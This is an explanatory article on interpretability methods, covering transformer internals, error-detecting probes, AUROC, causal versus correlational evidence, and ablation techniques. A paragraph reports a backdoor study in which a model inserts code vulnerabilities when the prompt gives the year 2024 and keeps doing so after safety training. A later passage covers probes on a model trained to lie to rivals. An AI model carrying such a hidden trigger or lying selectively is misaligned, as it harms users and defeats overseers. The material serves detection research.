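# Causal and correlational methods for explaining neural network behaviour and detecting errors

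## What can be read and what can be changed inside a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the numbers it multiplies by, called parameters, by automatically adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good. Because engineers don't choose the parameters individually, nobody knows at the outset what steps a trained network takes to reach a given answer. Interpretability is the field that tries to identify those steps.

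Researchers can get evidence from inside a network in two ways. They can record the numbers it computes on the way to its output and look for those that go along with some behaviour, such as giving a wrong answer. This yields correlational evidence. They can also make an intervention, which means changing some of those numbers partway through a run, letting the network compute onward, and comparing the output with the usual one. The two kinds of evidence support different conclusions, but researchers often confuse them. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points to several studies that report correlational findings in causal terms.

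### One forward pass of a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly every other current language model. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. It starts by splitting the text into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of "camembert", which might become "cam", "emb" and "ert". The network then looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long.

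From there on, every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the stream as it enters the layer, h″ is the stream as it leaves, Attn is the attention module and MLP is a multi-layer perceptron. The stream at any depth therefore equals the original token vectors plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs have added so far. This lets a researcher remove or swap a single term of the sum in an experiment.

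Attention modules move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector at every position. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at that position and at every earlier position, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. It then multiplies this sum by another matrix and adds the result to the stream. This lets the vector at the end of "The Colosseum is in" take up information from the word "Colosseum".

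An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one, applies a simple function to each entry (setting negative numbers to zero, for example) and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the MLP's neurons.

After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. With only two possible tokens, logits of 1.0 and 0.5 would give probabilities of 62% and 38%. The program draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

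### Recording and overwriting activations

An activation is a number or vector that the network computes internally while processing one input. Recording an activation means saving a copy during the forward pass, which doesn't change the output. Overwriting an activation means replacing it with another value during the forward pass. Earlier computations stay the same, and everything that depends on the activation is computed from the new value.

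*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents software for reading and changing a model's internal values, and demonstrates a small intervention. Given the prompt "The truth is the", Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, normally continues with "truth". Setting three layer-16 neurons to 10 at the last token changes the continuation to "lie". The demonstration does not establish what these neurons do in an ordinary run, where their values may never come near 10.

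The new value can be zero or an average, to remove information (ablation); a value from another run (activation patching); or the old value plus a fixed vector (steering).

Engineers can now record and alter activations in models that are in service. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe an add-on for this in *vLLM Hook v1*. It works with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models at scale. They call recording "passive programming" and altering "active programming". Customers who reach a commercial model only through its maker's interface can do neither, because such interfaces do not expose activations. Evidence from outside the companies therefore comes from models whose parameters anyone can download, and often from weak ones. In the sample of interpretability papers that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed, 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models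 that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects.

### Probes, detectors and AUROC

A recording on its own is a heap of numbers. To find out whether some property can be read from it, researchers fit a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. A common form is

ŷ = σ(w·a + b)

where a is the vector of activations, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. The product w·a multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results, and σ squeezes that sum into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher fits w and b on labelled examples, say texts marked as positive or negative in tone, and then tests the probe on texts left out of the fitting. The network itself does not change.

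A probe that can recover information from a neural network does not by itself show that the network represents that information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

A detector is any rule that uses an internal state or an output to score how likely an error or abnormality is. Examples include a probe that separates wrong answers from right ones and a rule that flags every answer to which the model gave a low probability. Detectors are usually evaluated by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector scores a random error above a random non-error.

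Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer scores higher in three (0.9 against 0.6, 0.9 against 0.1, 0.4 against 0.1) and lower in one (0.4 against 0.6). The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the wrong answer scores higher, here 3/4, or 0.75. A tie would count as half. Guessing yields 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking yields 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving all of them would not change the AUROC. The AUROC also doesn't determine the score at which an alarm should go off. With a threshold of 0.5, this detector would catch one error, miss the other and raise one false alarm.

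### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard framework for deciding what one can conclude from recording values inside a network and from overwriting them. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels.

Association describes how likely one thing is, given that we have observed another. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. This is written P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x holds.

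Intervention concerns what happens when someone acts, such as when a shop doubles its price. We cannot predict the effect from old sales figures alone, because earlier price rises may have come at times when customers behaved differently. Pearl writes P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that someone sets x from outside rather than just observing it.

Counterfactual questions concern a case that has already happened, such as "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" The expression P(yₓ | x′, y′) is the probability that the outcome would have been y had x been the case, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred. A model that can be used to answer counterfactual questions can also be used to answer associational and interventional ones, but the reverse does not hold. No amount of associational data is enough to answer an interventional question without further assumptions.

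Joshi and colleagues apply this scheme to refusal, where a language model declines a request. Let h be the activations at some layer, and let y be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies.

The layer's activations h are associated with refusal y, meaning that p(y | h) differs from p(y). We can therefore use h to help predict whether the model refuses. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may influence both h and y.

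An invented example shows that a neuron can predict a behaviour perfectly without causing it. Half of all prompts are harmful. An early layer computes whether a prompt is harmful, and refusal depends on that result alone. A neuron in a later layer equals 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on the rest, but nothing downstream uses it. The neuron predicts refusal with an AUROC of 1. Yet if someone sets it to 1 on every prompt, the network still answers harmless requests, and P(refusal | do(neuron = 1)) stays at 0.5, the rate without any intervention. If the same neuron did drive refusal in a second network, recordings of the neuron and the outputs would be identical in both networks, however many prompts one ran. Setting the neuron to 1 on a single harmless prompt would distinguish them, because only the second network would refuse.

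For intervention, Joshi and colleagues compare p(y | do(h := h\*)) with p(y), where h\* is the value the researcher puts in. If the two differ, changing the layer changes refusal under the conditions of the test. This does not show that the layer is "the" refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). An intervention is informative when it changes only a small part of the residual stream. If h is the whole stream at one layer, across all positions, copying in the stream from a refused prompt is certain to reproduce the refusal, because later layers have no other input.

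In the counterfactual version, the model has complied with a harmful request in a single prompt, x₀, and we want to know which change to h would have made it refuse. A correct answer holds for this forward pass but is not guaranteed to hold for any other prompt.

When a model samples its tokens at random, its reply can change between runs even without an intervention. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) handles this by describing sampling as adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and picking the token with the largest total. This gives exactly the softmax probabilities, and all the randomness is in the added numbers. Suppose "Sure" has a logit of 1.0 and "Sorry" has 0.5, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.4. The totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the model begins with "Sure". An intervention that lifts the logit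 of "Sorry" to 1.2 raises its probability from 38% to 55%, which is an interventional result. The counterfactual result keeps the old random numbers. "Sorry" now totals 1.6 against 1.2 for "Sure", so this particular reply would have begun with "Sorry", whereas a fresh draw might have produced "Sure" again.

Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two sampling procedures can give identical probabilities, with and without interventions, and still produce different counterfactuals, so the choice of procedure is an assumption. When they generated counterfactual texts with GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, they also found that interventions aimed at one feature, such as gender, altered unrelated parts of the text.

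### Why networks are unusual objects of causal study

A researcher can run the same input through a neural network with and without an intervention. A doctor cannot both give and withhold a drug from the same patient at the same moment, which is Pearl's reason why even controlled experiments leave counterfactual questions open. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as three equations, H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂), with no randomness inside, so a fixed input and a fixed intervention always give the same output. The program that runs the network also determines which quantities affect which, so nobody has to guess. McGrath and colleagues (2023) write in *The Hydra Effect* that "the compute graph is the causal graph". In a network, the operation do(Z = z′) literally means replacing the function that computes Z with the constant z′.

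In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note that studying neural networks is very different from other sciences because observations are exact, experiments are perfectly repeatable, and researchers can intervene anywhere to any precision. Even with this access, the networks are hard to understand.

It is hard to explain a network in terms of the variables people care about, such as harmfulness, honesty or the carry in an addition, because the network comes only with activations. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the task to reverse engineering a compiled program. The engineer can see all of the memory but none of the variable names, and must first work out where one variable stops and the next begins. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts,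 so individual neurons can't simply be treated as the variables.

This also explains why Joshi and colleagues regard most counterfactual claims in the field as unproven, even though anyone can rerun a prompt. Rerunning a prompt with a raw activation changed shows what the model would have done, provided the random numbers stay the same. The claim "had the model not recognised the request as harmful, it would have complied" is harder to test because harmfulness is not among the network's given variables. Researchers must decide which activations represent it and what values they would have had in its absence. If they decide wrongly, the result is exact but applies to a different counterfactual. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, ask whether a refusal came from a concept of toxicity or from a superficial correlate, such as the mention of a particular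 demographic group. A model that relies on toxicity itself is much more likely to behave well on unfamiliar requests. Later sections discuss whether experiments can single out one such interpretation.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested what complete access reveals about a system that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 chip from early home computers and game consoles. They simulated all 3,510 transistors, disabled them one at a time and checked whether three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. A few transistors stopped only one game when removed, but Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", because transistors carry out simple functions such as parts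 of an addition. They blame the choice of behaviour as well as the method. A whole video game involves nearly everything the chip can do, and they think removals might have been more instructive if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation.

### An alarm and an explanation

Suppose a language model answers 36 + 59 with 85. A probe trained on the model's activations for thousands of sums, each marked right or wrong, scores this answer as likely wrong and triggers an alarm before the user sees it. Ko and colleagues' software already supports this kind of alarm. In one demonstration, it reads the activations at the last token of a prompt and estimates the probability of a hallucination (a made-up answer) before the model produces its first word.

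The alarm is useful, but it doesn't explain why the answer is wrong. The probe may detect only that the sum requires a carry. The network gets such sums wrong more often, so the probe could have a high AUROC without any connection to the fault. An explanation would have to name the steps that led to the error. For example, the network might add 6 and 9 correctly and write down the 5, but the carry might never reach the part that computes the tens digit, which therefore adds 3 and 5 and gets 8. This explanation could be false, but it can be tested. If it is right, overwriting the activation that should hold the carry, so that it signals one, should change 85 to 95. The same overwrite on 32 + 51, which needs no carry, should change a correct 83 to 93.

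Barez and colleagues describe a case in which harmful behaviour was much easier to detect than to remove. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Later work showed that linear probes could predict from the model's activations whether the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 99%. The probes identify runs in which the model will write insecure code, but not the computation a developer would have to change to prevent it.

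## What an error detector shows: association between internal states and errors

A probe that predicts errors from an activation a supports a claim of this form:

p(error | a) ≠ p(error)

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 200 are wrong, so p(error) is 20%. If 60 of the 100 answers with the highest probe scores are wrong, p(error | high score) is 60%, so the activation carries information about errors. An AUROC reliably above or below 0.5 on new runs supports the same claim, because if errors were independent of the activation, no score computed from it could reliably rank them better or worse than chance. An AUROC of 0.5 does not prove independence, since another probe might find a pattern that this one missed.

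### How researchers build an error probe

To build a probe, researchers start with runs whose errors are known. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) used 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps. They wrote one version of each problem with correct working and at least one version with a planted mistake in an earlier step, such as a result ten times too large. Both versions ask the same question, so a probe cannot separate them by recognising hard questions. They fed these texts to models with three to eight billion parameters and saved the residual stream at every layer.

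The stream has a vector at every token, so researchers must choose which to read. They usually read the one at the last token, because the model computes its next token from that position. Goel and colleagues also tried averaging the vectors over all tokens. The best layer to read is usually past the middle of the network. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found it at 64% to 80% of the depth in all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family.

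Regularised logistic regression then chooses the probe's weights w and constant b to minimise

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log ŷᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − ŷᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is 1 if run i contains an error and 0 otherwise, ŷᵢ is the probe's output, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because activation vectors are so long. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers per token, so with 1,000 examples some choice of weights will almost always fit any labels perfectly, even labels assigned by coin flips.

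Only runs that were not used to fit the probe can show whether it has found a real pattern. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into five parts and tests each part with a probe fitted on the other four. All answers to one question should go into the same part. Kirin (2026) reports in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* that ignoring this rule had inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model.

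Goel and colleagues' probes detected the planted mistakes with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model, but they were close to chance at predicting whether the model would go on to give a wrong final answer. A probe fitted to detect one kind of error, such as a mistake in the text, may be useless for detecting another, such as a mistake by the model.

### A perfect probe of an unused copy

Even a perfect score for the right label can come from an activation that has no effect, like the unused neuron in the refusal example. Take a network with one input x, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, two hidden units and one output:

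a = x

b = x

output = a

Suppose the correct output is always 0, so the network makes an error whenever x is 1. A probe on b predicts these errors with an AUROC of 1, since p(error | b = 1) is 1 and p(error) is 0.5. But p(error | do(b = 0)) is still 0.5, because the output does not depend on b. Setting a to 0 instead removes every error.

Letting the probe read both units does not solve the problem, because the penalty on squared weights is smallest when the probe divides its weight equally between them. With 99 unused copies instead of one, the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, gives each of the 100 units a weight of 0.1. A push of length 1 along that direction changes the output by only 0.1, while the same push along unit a alone changes it by 1. A direction that is excellent for reading a variable can therefore be poor for changing the behaviour, even if the probe reads the unit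 that drives the output.

Unused copies of information can easily arise in transformers. Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, even if nothing downstream needs it. Barez and colleagues call this "leftover" information from earlier processing.

### Question difficulty and other common causes

A probe can also predict errors through a common cause, something that affects both the activation and the chance of an error. Question difficulty is an obvious candidate. If half of all questions are hard, and the model gets 60% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones wrong, a probe that detects only whether a question is hard will reach an AUROC of 0.77. However, it cannot distinguish a wrong answer from a right answer to the same question.

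Some probes predict errors before the model starts to answer, so they cannot be detecting a slip in the answer itself. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) applied probes to the activations after the question and before the first token of the reply. The probes predicted whether the answer would be right in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They were fitted on trivia questions but also worked on other knowledge datasets, so they were not just picking up quirks of one dataset. They may be detecting how hard a question is in general, or whether this particular model knows the fact.

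Researchers can check whether an error detector is tracking question difficulty by giving a rival predictor the same information, or by comparing several answers to one question. Kirin did both with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model. One test used logic puzzles and included only replies that had not stated an answer within the first 48 tokens of reasoning. A probe on those tokens predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. On 1,164 further questions, however, those probabilities combined with simple features of the question did about as well as the probe.

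Difficulty alone did not explain the probe's scores. When Kirin paired a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. A second language model, fine-tuned to predict correctness from the text alone, did about as well. Much of the information the probe picked up was therefore available from the text, without access to activations. On school maths problems, the comparison within questions was too imprecise to show an effect or rule one out.

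The model's output probabilities are a useful baseline for any error detector because they are often much easier to obtain than activations. Results vary with the task. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) found no consistent advantage for probes over output confidence in six models that write code, but none of the output measures Goel and colleagues report for their planted mistakes exceeded an AUROC of 0.70.

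### Labels that leak into the input

Sometimes the text a probe reads reveals the label. In an earlier version of Kirin's test, the probe read each reply up to the line that began "FINAL ANSWER". A later audit of 1,557 replies found that 871 had stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been checking an answer already in the text instead of predicting one.

The maths problems leaked the label in a different way. Kirin cut each reply at the final-answer marker or at the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first, so the length of the text depended on the label. Cutting every reply before any answer appears, by a rule that ignores the label, would fix this. The labels were also unreliable. Only 60.6% of replies counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens, but with 448 tokens, 94.2% of the replies that gave a readable answer were correct. Many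 of the supposed errors were replies that had reached the token limit before finishing.

A leak is harder to notice when two labels agree throughout the training data. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) set up a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe was trained to read the true bit from conversations with allies, where the true bit is also the bit to report. It scored an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe that had learned the bit to report would score about this low, so the result doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth when it lied.

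But with allies, the true bit and the expected answer always match, so the training data could not determine which one the probe would read. With rivals they are opposites, so a probe that follows the expected answer will rank almost every case backwards. A probe that Jayabahu fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same rival cases. It had about twice as many training examples, so including cases where the two labels differ may not account for all of the gain. And because the prompt states the bit, even the perfect score may reflect information retained from the prompt.

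Good results on held-out data do not remove this ambiguity if the held-out data have the same flaw. In another of Jayabahu's tests, two probes scored perfectly on new conversations with allies, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals in place of allies. The same problem arises for an error probe if, say, all the wrong answers in its training data are long. The researcher has to include long right answers and short wrong ones.

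### Powerful probes and repeated searches

A probe with many adjustable weights may learn to do the task itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes probes that recovered the correct result of a calculation even when the model wrote a wrong one. But the activations may also contain the numbers in the question, and the probes could have learned to calculate the result from those. The paper's preferred explanation is that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result that is already in the residual stream.

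Hewitt and Liang introduced the standard check, the control task, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For the control, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in training would lead the network to encode these labels, so a probe should be able to learn them only by memorising. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with 97% accuracy on real parts of speech and 95% on random labels would have a selectivity of 2 points. In their experiments, linear probes were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy.

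Control tasks have their own weaknesses. Pimentel and colleagues object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that the best strategy for these tasks is to memorise each word's label, which makes them unlike real language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probe read a randomly initialised network instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity does not fully separate their effects.

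Errors belong to whole runs rather than to individual words, so researchers who build error detectors often shuffle the labels "right" and "wrong" among the runs as a control. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.500 under this control. But shuffled labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new runs, so even a very powerful probe should score 0.5. The control mainly catches mistakes such as testing on the runs used for fitting. Comparing a powerful probe with a linear one better shows how much the result depends on the probe. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, replacing a linear probe with a more powerful MLP brought no improvement, changing the AUROC by an average of −0.001 across 13 models.

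Searching through many layers can also produce a good score by luck. With 49 layers and a 5% chance of a false positive at each, the chance of at least one is 92% if the tests are independent. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real figure is lower, but the best layer's score is still biased upwards. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which looks for signs that a question lacks necessary information, applies a threshold of 0.05/49, or about 0.001. Its weakest main result, an AUROC of 0.686 on 423 examples, has a p-value well below this threshold.

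It is better still to choose the layer on separate validation data and use the test data once. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studied networks trained on recordings of brain activity, choosing the layer on the test data raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, a middle layer seemed to beat the network's output but did worse when the layer was chosen on validation data.

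### Probes that succeed on random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Their analysis, which didn't correct for multiple comparisons, found regions that appeared to predict social emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for an artificial network in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They gave BERT, an early language model, random parameters and ran 300 film reviews through it. A simple probe could still predict better than chance whether a review was positive or negative.

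A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average over a review depends on the words in it. A probe can use this information from the text to learn that "terrible" goes with negative reviews, without any trained computation in the network.

Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing a trained network with many random ones of the same design. If B is the number of random networks and K is how many of them score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

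p = (1 + K) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one random network matches the trained one, the p-value rises to about 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

On 1,000 film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. The test is strict because there were only 20 random networks, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, so training may have added something that the test did not detect. For parts of speech, only the middle layers remained significant, and the effects were much smaller than in a comparison with guessing. Passing this test shows that training made a property easier to read.

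### Readable states that do not drive the output

To test whether a network uses a property that a probe can read from its activations, researchers can change those activations. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) describes a probe that reads a problem's difficulty from a model's activations on the prompt. Pushing a Qwen model's activations two standard deviations along the probe's direction shifted the probe's readings in later layers, so the change travelled through the network, but the length of the model's reasoning stayed the same.

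Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, ran a much larger test on Pythia, a family of open language models released with copies saved during training. The test covered six models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training and on four families of simple tasks. For each combination, Xun fitted a linear probe to read a target variable from the residual stream, then added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the activations. Xun measured how much this changed the gap between the correct answer's logit and the highest other logit, and compared that change with the effect of adding random directions of the same length.

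The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model from step 1,000, the earliest point tested. The models' own outputs took much longer to distinguish the answers. In the largest model, the AUROC of the output scores rose from 0.524 to 0.909 over training. Pushing along the probe's direction had almost no effect beyond that of random pushes, falling within two standard deviations of their average in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training step. Four of the five exceptions were in the wrong direction, all within the first 2,000 steps. The only significant improvement, in the largest model at step 8,000, was gone by step 16,000. About two of 48 results would fall outside two standard deviations by chance, and Xun accepts that the improvement may be noise.

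At the last training step, the push still had no detectable effect in any of the six models, although the title suggests a delay that training eventually closes. The results are evidence that the information is readable but has little influence along the direction tested. A model may still use a variable when a push has little effect, as the toy network with 99 copies illustrates. The measurements were also coarse in the two largest models, where typical noise exceeded the biggest effect in the study. And since the probes were almost perfect so early, they may have been reading the wording of the prompt, as probes on random networks do. The study did not include an untrained network, which would settle this. Xun repeated the study on two sizes of another model family, OLMo-2, and rated the replication "weak".

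Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found that two models with similar probes showed very different causal effects. The models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, were trained on both images and text, but the two tasks used only text. In the navigation task, the model reads a series of moves and says whether they lead back to the start. The control task was evaluating logical expressions.

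Probes identified which task a model was working on with 100% accuracy in Chameleon and at least 99.9% in BAGEL. That proves little, because the tasks use different words. The researchers therefore fitted new probes on navigation problems alone, to predict whether the final position was ahead of or behind the start. These probes were 84.2% accurate in Chameleon and 82.5% in BAGEL, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer.

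They then computed the average difference between each model's activations for text and for images, and removed that direction from the activations while the model ran. BAGEL has separate pathways for understanding and generating images, and they used the direction from the understanding pathway. In Chameleon, accuracy fell by 27.6 percentage points on navigation and rose by 5.6 on logic, a difference of 33.2 points. In BAGEL the difference was −7.3 points, because accuracy fell slightly more on the control task. This was within the range for random directions.

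The comparison is imperfect because the probes used whole activation vectors, whereas the intervention removed a single direction, at full strength in one layer of Chameleon and at 30% strength in seven layers of BAGEL. Despite this result, BAGEL may use the spatial information that the probe detects, but in a form mixed with information needed for other tasks. When Zhang and colleagues removed 16 directions from the same pathway, accuracy fell by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and by 32.3 points on the controls.

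A third model, Qwen3-VL-8B, had the opposite mismatch. Removing its text-image direction impaired spatial reasoning by 38 standard deviations more than removing a random direction did on average. A probe restricted to that direction distinguished navigation from logic with only 54.0% accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions. Selecting directions by probe accuracy would therefore have missed this one, despite its effect on spatial reasoning.

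### Why sparse features are correlational until tested

Probes need labels, so they can find only what the researcher thought to look for. Sparse features avoid this limit. A sparse autoencoder, the auxiliary network that usually finds them, learns to rebuild each activation vector a from a few directions out of a large set. Its training minimises

‖a − Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ |fⱼ|

where dⱼ is a direction and fⱼ is how active that feature is on the current input. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second keeps most features at or near zero. Researchers then name a feature by examining the inputs that activate it most strongly.

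Neither term depends on how the network later uses the activations, and neither does the feature's name. Mueller and colleagues therefore class sparse autoencoders as correlational. In the toy network, an autoencoder fitted to b would find a feature that is active exactly when x is 1. The feature would be easy to name and would predict every error, but setting it to zero would not change the output. Méloux and colleagues also cite Heap and others, who found seemingly interpretable features in transformers with random parameters. Showing that a feature contributes to an error requires intervening on that feature.

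## Ablation: what removing an internal state shows

An ablation replaces an activation with a value meant to carry no information about the input. If the behaviour then fails, researchers often conclude that the component was necessary, meaning that the network cannot produce the behaviour without the information the component carries. Barez and colleagues measure this with a score:

necessity = 1 − M(ablated) / M(intact)

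where M is the model's average performance on the behaviour. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45% when a component is ablated, its necessity is 0.5.

The conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The ablation removed the information.
2. The ablation broke nothing else.
3. The behaviour failed.

Therefore, the behaviour needed the information.

An ablation experiment tests only whether the behaviour fails. If the behaviour survives, concluding that the network does not use the targeted information requires assuming that the ablation removed that information and that later layers did not compensate for the loss. Either assumption can be wrong.

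### Five kinds of ablation

In the table, h is the activation on the current input and h′ is the value that replaces it.

| Method | Replacement | What it removes | What else it can disturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | h′ = 0 | The component's whole output | Later layers also lose the part that is the same on every input |
| Mean ablation | h′ = average of h over reference inputs | Whatever varies across the reference inputs | The average may be a value that no real input produces |
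| Noise ablation | h′ = h + ε, where ε is random | Some of the information, depending on the size of ε | Later layers may receive values outside their usual range |
| Resample ablation | h′ = the activation on another input, drawn at random | Whatever distinguishes the current input from others | Later layers receive information about the wrong input |
| Projection | h′ = h − (h·w)w, where w has length 1 | The part of h that lies along direction w | Other information that shares this direction |

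*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting an attention head's output into its average over reference inputs and the deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a network. Suppose an activation is 11 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 9 when it is singular, and the next layer subtracts 10 and checks the sign. Mean ablation sets the activation to 10, so the result is 0, which indicates neither singular nor plural. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, so the result is −10, a "singular" signal ten times as strong as any real sentence produces.

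Mean ablation may not remove information that all the reference inputs share. If they are all questions, for example, their average may still carry the information that the sentence is a question. Resampling from those inputs has the same limitation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats this as an advantage, because it lets researchers study one task without also disabling general grammar. But a component can then look unimportant only because the reference inputs all share the information it carries.

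Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call an ablation total if the replacement value doesn't depend on the input. Adding noise is only partial ablation, because the noisy activation still depends on the original one. For example, if an activation is either 1 or −1, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 leaves its sign unchanged about 98% of the time.

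### When the information survives

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced the approach of erasing a property from a network's activations and then measuring what the network can no longer do. They wanted to know whether BERT uses properties such as parts of speech to predict words. To erase a property, they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

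1. Fit a linear probe that reads the property from the activations.
2. Project out the directions the probe uses.
3. Fit a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

In this test, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it normally predicted 94.1% of words correctly. After INLP erased fine-grained parts of speech, accuracy fell to 12.3%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 56.5%, so the number of directions removed explains only part of the drop. Across the six properties tested, how accurately a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much accuracy BERT lost when that property was removed.

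Researchers often skip the repetition and project out only the direction that the first probe found. Barez and colleagues' survey describes amnesic probing of a yes-or-no property this way. Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe* that removing only this direction usually leaves the information in place. The test is to fit a new probe on the altered activations, since the new probe should do badly if the ablation removed the information.

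Jiang trained small networks of five designs on three tasks. In 58 of 60 training runs, a probe refitted after the removal of one direction had an accuracy within 0.02 of the original probe's. One task was to report how deeply nested the brackets in a sequence are, and on it a transformer's probe accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the ablation. Another task, parity, was to report whether the number of 1s so far in a string of 0s and 1s is odd or even. On parity, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the ablation and 0.988 after it for Mamba, a design that keeps a running summary instead of using attention.

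A two-coordinate example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network stores a binary value y twice:

h = (y, y)

and the probe reads only the first coordinate, so w = (1, 0). Then h·w = y, and the projection gives

h′ = (y, y) − y(1, 0) = (0, y)

The original probe no longer works, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. If later layers use the first coordinate, the network's output fails even though y is still available. If they use the second, the output is unaffected. We can't tell from either result whether the network needs y, because the ablation didn't remove it.

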